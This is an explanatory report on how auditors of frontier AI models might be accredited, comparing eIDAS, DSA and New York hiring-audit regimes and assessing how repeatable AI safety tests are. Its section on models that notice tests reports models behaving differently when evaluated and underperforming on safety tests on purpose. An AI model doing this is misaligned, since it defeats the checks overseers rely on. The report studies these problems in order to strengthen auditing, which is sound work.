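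A developer's own framework is a weak standard for an audit partly because the developer can rewrite it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. An assessor could have marked that as a failure without knowing anything about AI. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may have been sensible, but if Farol revoked a certificate late, it could not extend its own deadline to 48 hours.

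### Which standards exist already

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by two European standards bodies on how to assess AI systems, sorts standards into levels according to what they govern. A simplified version of that scheme shows where the gap is:

| What the document governs | Electronic signatures | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The accreditor | ISO/IEC 17011 | The same |
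| The general kind of assessment | ISO/IEC 17065 (certifying products, processes and services) | The same, or ISO/IEC 17025 (testing), 17020 (inspection), 17029 (checking claims) or 17021-1 (certifying management systems) |
| How to do that assessment in this field | ETSI EN 319 403-1 | ISO/IEC 42006, for management systems only |
| What the company or its product must do | ETSI's standards for each service | ISO/IEC 42001 for management systems; otherwise mainly the EU's Code of Practice and developers' own frameworks |

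An AI auditor can already be accredited to check management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO notes that accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. BSI (2026) announced in March 2026 that American, British and Dutch accreditors had accredited it for this work.

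Anthropic obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), six months before ISO published the standard for bodies that issue such certificates, so accreditors evidently did not wait for that standard before accrediting certifiers. But the certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI risks, and an auditor could issue it without deciding whether any particular model is dangerous. PwC's 2010 certificate for DigiNotar also covered a management system.

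ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, could cover AI evaluations. An accreditor would confirm that a laboratory can properly run a named test, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks, but would not decide what score is safe. The standard allows laboratories to use methods they have developed themselves if they first show that the methods suit the purpose. An evaluation would still have to give much the same result when another team repeated it.

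ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which an expert examines something and may use professional judgement to decide whether it meets general requirements. It would suit an auditor who visits a data centre to see who can reach the model's weights. It also shows that accreditation does not require a numerical limit for everything. CEN-CENELEC's report uses ISO's definition of a "specified requirement", which is only a "need or expectation that is stated" and can be general. Anthropic's weapons threshold would probably meet that definition. In practice, however, an accreditor cannot accept so much judgement that the verdict depends mainly on which auditor the developer hired.

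CEN and CENELEC are also writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems and gave the missing standards as one reason. The two bodies' report on conformity assessment also appeared a year after the due date in its catalogue entry. These standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so even once they are finished, an auditor could not use them to determine whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

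The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because it deals with the most capable models. OpenAI (2026) has published an explanation of how its practices fit the Code and California law, and an auditor could compare this with what the company does. But the Code lets each developer define its own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has written an example of the kind of framework the Code requires, with headings for risk tiers, qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources. An auditor who checked only for the right headings would pass this example, even though METR warns that it does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

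The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of AI, but leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it could help an auditor review how a company makes decisions, but not decide whether a safeguard is strong enough.

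### The objection from industry

In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, a bill that would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an automated summary of the hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors. Without them, she argued, a register would encourage poor audits and distrust.

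The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, made a similar case against SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organisations. Auditing methods differ with the system, the risk and the purpose of the audit, so a state that designates auditors now may favour certain methods before anyone knows which work. The Alliance also complained that the bill did not require auditors to have minimum experience, independently validated methods or recognised accreditation, even though customers and courts would give weight to the state's approval.

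Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The Chamber represents businesses that might come under pressure to buy audits. The Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose models the auditors would examine, although they also include EY, which sells audits. The Alliance would rather have companies run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments, which would spare them an outside auditor. The objection could still be right, but a company that wants to avoid audits can always argue that they should wait for another standard.

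The Alliance also seems to support some forms of accreditation. In its letter, it asks California to build on existing national and international accreditation instead of creating its own system. The EU took roughly that approach to signatures. The Alliance also notes that the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has published more than 20 standards. It complains that SB 813 does not require accreditation, which makes sense only if auditors could already get some useful kind of accreditation.

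Firms that sell audits have the opposite interest but see much the same gap. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that provides accredited AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not define who may carry out the promised assessments or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Neither would have to wait until experts agree on how to measure a model's ability to help build weapons.

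### Nine years of voluntary standards

The history of eIDAS answers part of the industry's objection. When its rules on trust services took effect in July 2016, assessors needed accreditation, but the law named no standards for their audits. Officials only "promoted" the relevant ones, according to 2018 slides from ENISA, and each assessor could have its own certification scheme.

Accreditors converged on common standards without being required to. By ENISA's count, all the accreditations were under ISO/IEC 17065, and 95 per cent used EN 319 403, the ETSI standard for assessors. The European Commission made common standards binding only in October 2025, more than nine years after the system started. Auditors can therefore be approved before a government settles the official standards.

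But the assessors had plenty of written standards to choose from. ETSI (2016) published the first version of EN 319 411-1, the standard for certificate issuers, in February 2016, before the eIDAS rules took effect, and earlier ETSI standards already existed in DigiNotar's time. AI auditors have no comparable documents to converge on. The eIDAS regulation also contained some precise requirements, such as the 24-hour limit, which assessors would have had to apply even without the ETSI standards. No AI law sets a figure for how much help with a weapon is too much.

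Even with these advantages, countries disagreed over video identification, a much narrower question than whether a model's safeguards are adequate. AI auditors using different private methods would probably disagree more often and about more important things.

This history weakens the case for requiring official standards more than the case for requiring written ones. Someone has to write down what an auditor checks and how, but it need not be an international committee. Under eIDAS, assessors and trade associations can own schemes, and AI auditors could start the same way. The European Commission also requires scheme owners to publish a summary. Similar summaries would let outsiders compare AI auditing schemes, and a government could later make the best parts of those schemes binding.

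### Starting with process, independence and security

Although nobody can yet certify a frontier model as safe, a government could still approve auditors for narrower work. It could start by approving them to check whether a developer follows its own procedures and protects its models from theft. It could also check whether the auditors themselves are independent. The ISO standards for assessors already require impartiality, so an accreditor can examine, for instance, whether an auditor's pay depends on its conclusions, without needing to understand the model.

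Information security has more settled standards than model safety. CEN-CENELEC lists ISO/IEC 27001 for security management and ISO/IEC 27006-1 for the bodies that certify companies to it. An auditor with a background in these standards could check many of the controls on a model's weights, but ISO/IEC 27001 is for organisations of every kind and does not specify protection against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's policy refers instead to SL4, a level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, for its more serious thresholds. An approval to audit weight security could specify that scale.

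Medical software offers a precedent for judging a product by how its maker works. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under the EU's earlier medical device rules reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so they expected its makers to have their whole quality system assessed, including how they developed the software and monitored it after sale. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC knows of no software device maker that has chosen one of the alternatives based on product checks or production control.

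A process audit can miss whether a model is dangerous, which is what the public most wants to know. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Under its policy, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time even if the company had badly misjudged the danger of a model. A process audit is still useful, because a company that skips its own tests is unlikely to notice a dangerous capability. But the auditor's entry on a trusted list should describe the accreditation as covering procedures rather than AI safety.

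An auditor can also add technical tests to a process audit. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, a company with its own standard for AI agents. It combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of the company's agents. These tests are for AI agents that businesses use, so they would not be enough for a frontier developer, but an auditor could combine a controls examination with regular technical tests there too.

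### Checking what developers claim

An auditor could also check whether a developer's statements about its model are true, without deciding what makes a model safe. ISO/IEC 17029 covers this kind of work, and CEN-CENELEC's report lists a "claim" among the things an assessor can assess. Companies already use such checks for their greenhouse gas reports, where an outside verifier examines the evidence for the emissions figures.

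OpenAI made several claims of this kind about Astra in August 2026. It said it was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and that it monitored all agentic uses of Astra for risky actions, including during training and evaluation. An auditor with enough access could look for unmonitored uses and, if it found one, report that the monitoring claim was false. OpenAI's decision to treat the model as possibly Critical was a judgement, but the auditor could check whether the company then did what it said.

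Weapons thresholds are harder to audit, but a developer could replace the claim that its model gives no significant help with one that an auditor can check. For example, it might claim that in a trial with 60 science graduates, those who used the model completed at most 10 per cent more steps than the others. Marlpit could bring in a biological laboratory to check who took part, how they scored, and whether the developer had left out another trial with a worse result. A government or the public could then decide whether 10 per cent is acceptable, since an auditor has no special right to make that decision.

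The drawback is that developers would choose their own claims. A company could describe how often its safety committee meets but make no claim about biological weapons. The law would therefore have to list the subjects every developer must make a claim about. Auditors would also have to reject claims too vague to check. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises not to deploy models with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An auditor should ask what evidence would show that this was untrue.

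Claim-checking also needs written rules. Under ISO/IEC 17029, these rules form a programme, which the accreditor examines much as it would a certification scheme. A programme for weapons trials might specify how many people must take part, how to choose them, and how the auditor should search for unreported results. People would still have to agree on a lot, but much less than for a standard that defines a safe model, because the programme doesn't have to set an acceptable level of risk.

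ISO/IEC 17029 also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about the future is plausible. An auditor could verify a developer's claim that its safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 attempts to misuse the model last month, but could only validate a claim that they will hold for the next six months, since attackers may find new methods. Marlpit could seal a report on both claims, but the report would have to identify which one Marlpit had verified and which it had only validated.

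## Are AI safety tests repeatable enough to certify from?

A written standard helps only if auditors who apply it get nearly the same result. Suppose Marlpit and a rival run the same written test on the same safeguards, and Marlpit finds that they block 990 of 1,000 misuse attempts while the rival finds that they block 870.

Current AI tests can produce differences of that size. Auditors can reduce them considerably by fixing the settings in advance and repeating each test, so a certificate could reasonably report what a named model did under stated conditions. The evidence does not yet support certifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

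### Lead in the paint

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one team repeats a test on the same item under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different teams, with their own staff and equipment, test the same item. Validity is whether the test measures what people want to know.

A laboratory that measures the lead in a toy rattle's paint three times and gets 80, 81 and 79 parts per million has good repeatability. If a second laboratory gets 95 from the same paint and the limit is 90, reproducibility is poor enough to change whether the rattle passes. Even if both laboratories agree about the lead, the paint test isn't a valid test of the rattle's safety when the real danger is a loose bead.

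Accreditors check reproducibility by having several laboratories test the same sample, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist. For example, an organiser might mix a batch of paint, confirm that it is uniform, and send portions to perhaps twenty laboratories, which measure it without seeing each other's results. The organiser then divides each result's distance from the accepted value by the normal spread between laboratories. A score of two or less is satisfactory by convention, and a laboratory that scores above three has to find the cause.

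AI auditors could do the same, and in one respect more easily, because every copy of a downloadable model is identical. If only the developer can run the model, auditors would depend on the developer to give them all the same version. The organiser could also train a model to have a known dangerous skill, as chemists add a known amount of lead to a sample, and see which auditors detect the skill. The nearest equivalents so far are joint exercises by government AI institutes.

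### Three institutes, one model

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, in per cent:

| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
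| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes' first maths scores differed by more than five points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how the software extracted the final answer and how long a response could be. After they corrected these differences, the scores were within two points of each other.

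The institutes deliberately used different prompts to test reading comprehension. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but the American one is probably closer to what the model can do, and the British one to what a casual user would get. An assessment scheme has to specify which of these it is meant to measure.

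These were easy tests with known answers, and three laboratories are too few to establish how much results normally vary. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

The third exercise, in 2025, was harder. It tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the institutes ran two models on 119 hacking puzzles, ten times each. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model had inconsistent results on 49 per cent, solving them in some runs but not in others. The other model had inconsistent results on 57 per cent. A single run would therefore have given an arbitrary answer on about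 half of these puzzles. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five runs and then levelled off.

Some failures were caused by faults in the test environment rather than by the models. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of such faults appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's.

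Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Seah and colleagues found that two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the AI grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient. In one case the task was to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI graders classed it as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether sending a doctor someone's personal data without anonymising it was a failure.

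### Runs, settings and software

Later studies show similar variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix software faults. Results varied between runs even at "temperature zero", a setting that should make a model choose its most likely output every time. Scores also differed by up to 24.9 points depending on whether an agent was credited if any of its repeated attempts succeeded or only if all of them did.

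An auditor needs to measure both whether a model ever succeeds over repeated trials and whether it succeeds in all of them. One success in ten matters when testing whether a model can write a cyberattack, because an attacker can keep trying. The second measure is needed for safeguards, which have to hold every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores fall when models must be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The study gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times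 each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

These aren't safety tests, and the researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, so the failure rates don't carry over to safeguards. But by the same arithmetic, a safeguard that works 98 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of failing at least once in 16 independent attempts.

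The tester's choices can matter as much as chance. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran nominally the same test of one small model in three widely used software packages. The scores differed by about 22 points on a test of truthfulness and 23 on one of social bias, because the packages scored different things. For example, one compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, while another compared only those of the letters A to D. The paper also tested three small models under many plausible settings. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, changing only the settings could produce every possible ranking of the three. Unless the certification scheme fixed the settings beforehand, an auditor could therefore choose ones that favoured a client without breaking any rule. Larger models may be less sensitive to these choices.

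The software that lets a model act as an agent adds more variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the combinations of agent set-up and task finished in some runs but not in others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was about 0.44 when the tasks came from one set and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over nine sets.

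Evaluators now have some common guidance on these problems. The international network, since renamed NAAIMES, published its first advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials of each question, checking AI graders against people, and recording the model version and every setting. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But it leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendencies, and how much a model helps people cause harm, which are the tests frontier AI auditors most need guidance on. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

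### When a low score means a weak test

A model may fail a hacking test because the tester gave it unclear instructions, too few tools or too little time, just as a laboratory may fail to find lead in a sample because its instrument is poor. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

A test's result can depend on the computing budget, for example. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests that varied how many tokens (short words or parts of words) a model could process before it was stopped. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until its budget reached at least 30 million tokens. The institute also estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best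 models, this rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

In the 2025 joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a limit that was generous for one generation can be too low to show much of what the next can do. An accreditation scheme that fixed the limit in a standard would need to revise the limit often. A larger budget does not always help. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it could not check its own answers.

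A test can also be too easy. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking tests, so the results could no longer show the limits of those models' abilities. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, which is less than the 14-hour estimate.

### Models that notice the test

Unlike paint, an AI model may behave differently in a test because it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), concluded that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". It also pointed to evidence that some models have begun to underperform in safety tests, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

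Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who they thought they were talking to. When the models thought they were talking to employees of AI companies, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the problem harder to detect. NAAIMES likewise warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

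Comparing laboratories would not expose this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, twenty auditors could all get the same reassuring result, which would be repeatable and reproducible but not valid. One remedy is to check how the model behaves in ordinary use, when nothing suggests a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to do this. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both test results and records of real use, and they depend on the developer for the records.

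### Three hundred clean runs

Marlpit asks a model 300 times for help with a cyberattack, and the safeguards hold every time. If their true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent. Marlpit can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

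A rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a popular model may receive a great many requests:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Three hundred test runs without a failure are consistent with a safeguard that never fails, but also with one that fails in 1% of runs, or ten million times in a billion.

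Even the limit of ten million assumes that the runs are independent. If Marlpit used 30 different requests ten times each, and the model always treats a given request the same way, it has only 30 independent results, and the limit on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent. The limit also assumes that Marlpit recognises every failure. If its AI grader misses one in three, the limit rises to about 1.5 per cent. Marlpit must also decide on the number of runs beforehand and report all of them, because otherwise a developer could keep adjusting the safeguards and publish only the first clean batch.

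The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the test requests are a fair sample of what people will ask. Kelly and colleagues describe four nearly identical spatial puzzles, one of which 15 of the 18 models failed. The models failed that puzzle in 78 of 108 runs and the other three in 11 of 324. A tester who had tried only those three would have estimated a failure rate of about 3 per cent and missed a puzzle that models failed 72 per cent of the time. Attackers search for such weak spots and share them, so their requests are not a random sample.

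The model and its safeguards must also stay the same for the whole billion uses.

### How long a result stays valid

The 24-month audit cycle of eIDAS suits a company like Farol, whose clerks check identity cards much the same way each year. Frontier models change much faster. Kelly and colleagues published their paper in November 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they tested had come out after 26 July that year. In those four months, OpenAI alone went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

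A model can change without its users doing anything. By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. *AgentStripes* (2026) warns that once a provider replaces a model under the same name, nobody may be able to reproduce the old model's behaviour, so auditors need to keep the original outputs as well as the scores.

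Abilities also grow quickly from one model to the next. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete on a fixed budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace continued, the length would increase about 34-fold over a 24-month eIDAS audit cycle, so a cycle copied from eIDAS would be far too slow.

It makes more sense to let events trigger a new assessment, as in the live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose. These events seem the most important:

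| Event | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | All tests |
| The developer changes the safeguards or the model's standing instructions | Tests of misuse |
| Users get new tools or a much larger computing budget | Tests of dangerous abilities |
| Someone publishes a way around the safeguards | Tests of misuse |
| The model contributes to serious harm | The tests that should have given warning |

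Outsiders can trigger some of these events even if the developer doesn't change the model. Cheaper computing can also trigger them, because it lets more people use abilities they couldn't afford before. So the developer can't be the only one with a duty to report changes.

Developers make small changes too often for a full audit each time. After each change, the auditor could instead rerun a short, secret set of tests and order a full assessment if the results moved by more than the normal variation between runs. The auditor must first measure that variation, so repeatability matters here too. Reports should also expire on a set date, in case everyone misses an event that calls for reassessment. Six months would probably be too long for the most capable models, given how many OpenAI released in four months.

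### Assessments that already give stable answers

Some tests of models are already fairly repeatable. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a safety score from 0 to 100. A single run of a safe model typically scored 8.3 points away from the ten-run result. With nine runs the gap fell to 0.9 points, though the nine were drawn from the same ten, so close agreement was inevitable. Repeating a test costs money, but it is a simple remedy for random variation, and an accreditor can easily check that an auditor has done it.

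Positive findings are also more stable than negative ones. If Marlpit shows that a model can break into a properly secured test system, Marlpit can give the working attack to another auditor to try. One success is enough to prove the ability. An auditor could therefore certify today that a model has crossed a clear capability threshold, but not that the model is below it.

Checking records and procedures avoids most of the problems with testing models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of frontier AI developers, distinguishes rerunning a developer's tests from reviewing its methods and its safety argument. Rerunning tests often exposes coding errors and sensitivity to small changes in prompts, and some randomness always remains. Documents do not change between readings, and two competent auditors should agree on whether a company published a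 report by its deadline or whether a former employee's pass still opens the server room.

Auditors may agree less often when a question requires judgement. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a safety argument vary with the reviewer's expertise, and that documents show how a company meant its systems to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Security audits involve both fact and judgement. An auditor can check whether an access pass works, but has to judge whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

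## What happened when audits were required before standards existed?

Two laws, neither written for frontier models, required companies to hire outside auditors before anyone had settled how to do the audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires them for software that helps employers choose staff.

### The platform audits

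The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. Article 37 requires an independent audit of each one every year. The first round, published in late 2024, covered 19 services, including Facebook, Amazon's shop and Wikipedia. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will need such an audit too.

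The auditor checks dozens of obligations. Some are simple, such as naming a contact point for the authorities. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader and require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to things like public health, civic debate and fundamental rights.

The platform chooses its auditor, and no accreditor or public authority approves the firm first. The platform also pays for the audit, as Google (2025) points out in its response to its own. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the conditions the firm must meet: it needs expertise in risk management and technical matters, may not have sold the platform other services in the past twelve months, may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and must step down after ten years.

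In October 2023 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation under the DSA, with detailed rules for conducting the audits. For each obligation, the auditor must reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, with "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute degree of certainty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. But the regulation sets no common benchmarks for compliance. According to Zornetta, large audit firms objected to this during the consultation, because results would be hard to compare if each auditor chose its own criteria.

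### Grading against the platform's own answers

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook were mostly the wording of the law, plus Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, and suspension as a 24-hour block. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY was not to give opinions on legal interpretation. According to X's 2025 audit report, X is likewise responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks".

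This approach can hide failures. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention this. Holznagel suggests EY missed the problem because it had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

Auditors also did little testing of their own, and on systemic risks they mostly checked whether a platform had followed a process. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) gives the example of the extra risk assessment a platform must carry out before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment. They would have had to decide what "critical" meant before they could say that a particular launch had needed one.

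### What the audits found

The third round of audits was still incomplete at the start of December 2026, so the second, published in late 2025, is the latest with full figures. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports. Nineteen had a negative overall opinion, one was positive (Stripchat), one was positive with comments (Snapchat), and two gave no opinion (Facebook and Instagram). KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the system looks, but the results it reports are unflattering.

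The overall opinions say little, because a platform that fails one obligation gets the same result as one that fails twenty. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Of those conclusions, 79 per cent were positive, 15 per cent positive with comments and 6 per cent negative, compared with 72, 17 and 11 per cent a year earlier. The results varied widely between obligations:

| Obligation, 2025 round | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
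|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most willing to fail platforms on a duty they could check by looking at messages and dates. On systemic risks, where the law is vaguest, they mostly passed the platforms and added comments. This is probably because auditors need a clear requirement before they will tell a paying client that it has failed. Platforms seem unlikely to be so much better at protecting public health than at sending notifications.

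KPMG gives no overall figure for obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Zornetta's table of first-round results by platform shows 110 of 1,305 applicable requirements, or 8 per cent. In 53 cases, the auditor gave no conclusion because the Commission was investigating the platform. In the other 57, the auditor lacked evidence, and 30 of those were for Booking.com.

Even counting the results is difficult. For the same 19 first-round reports, Zornetta's table lists 39 findings of non-compliance, about 3 per cent, whereas KPMG puts negative conclusions at 11 per cent. Zornetta also has a "partly compliant" category, which probably includes some findings that KPMG counts as negative.

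The rise in positive conclusions is also ambiguous, since platforms may have improved or may have learned what their auditors wanted to see. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service, with the same auditor. Part of that increase may come from the counting method, because its auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each verdict once for every obligation in the article.

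### The auditor that X replaced

Most auditors in the first round gave no opinion on obligations the Commission was investigating. They were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group, which reasoned that the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for these omissions.

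FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow the guidance. It gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk, partly because X had not properly examined how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation.

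According to KPMG, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's obligations but still issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and issued no overall opinion.

A stricter auditor is not always right, either. FTI found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. Auditors also cannot force a platform to change. Under the DSA, a platform may reject an auditor's recommendation if it explains why and says what it will do instead. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that, in the 2026 round, FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site.

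### New York's hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must not have helped make or use the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The auditor does not need accreditation or any particular qualification.

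Unlike the DSA, the city's rules contain a formula. Suppose a hotel chain's software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 192 of 800 women. The selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent, so the "impact ratio" for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The auditor calculates such ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The rules set no minimum, so a chain with a ratio of 0.4 could post it and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

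For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If the hotel chain's managers, in its judgment, give interviews at least as much weight as the software's score, it can conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. An outsider who finds nothing posted can't tell whether the chain is exempt, has no such software, or is ignoring the law.

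Nearly all the audits that employers did post showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people involved with the law. They found that the law had not clearly defined the tools it covered or what an independent auditor was, so auditors, vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves. Auditors disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor and had trouble getting data from the companies. Industry lobbying had also narrowed the definition of a covered tool.

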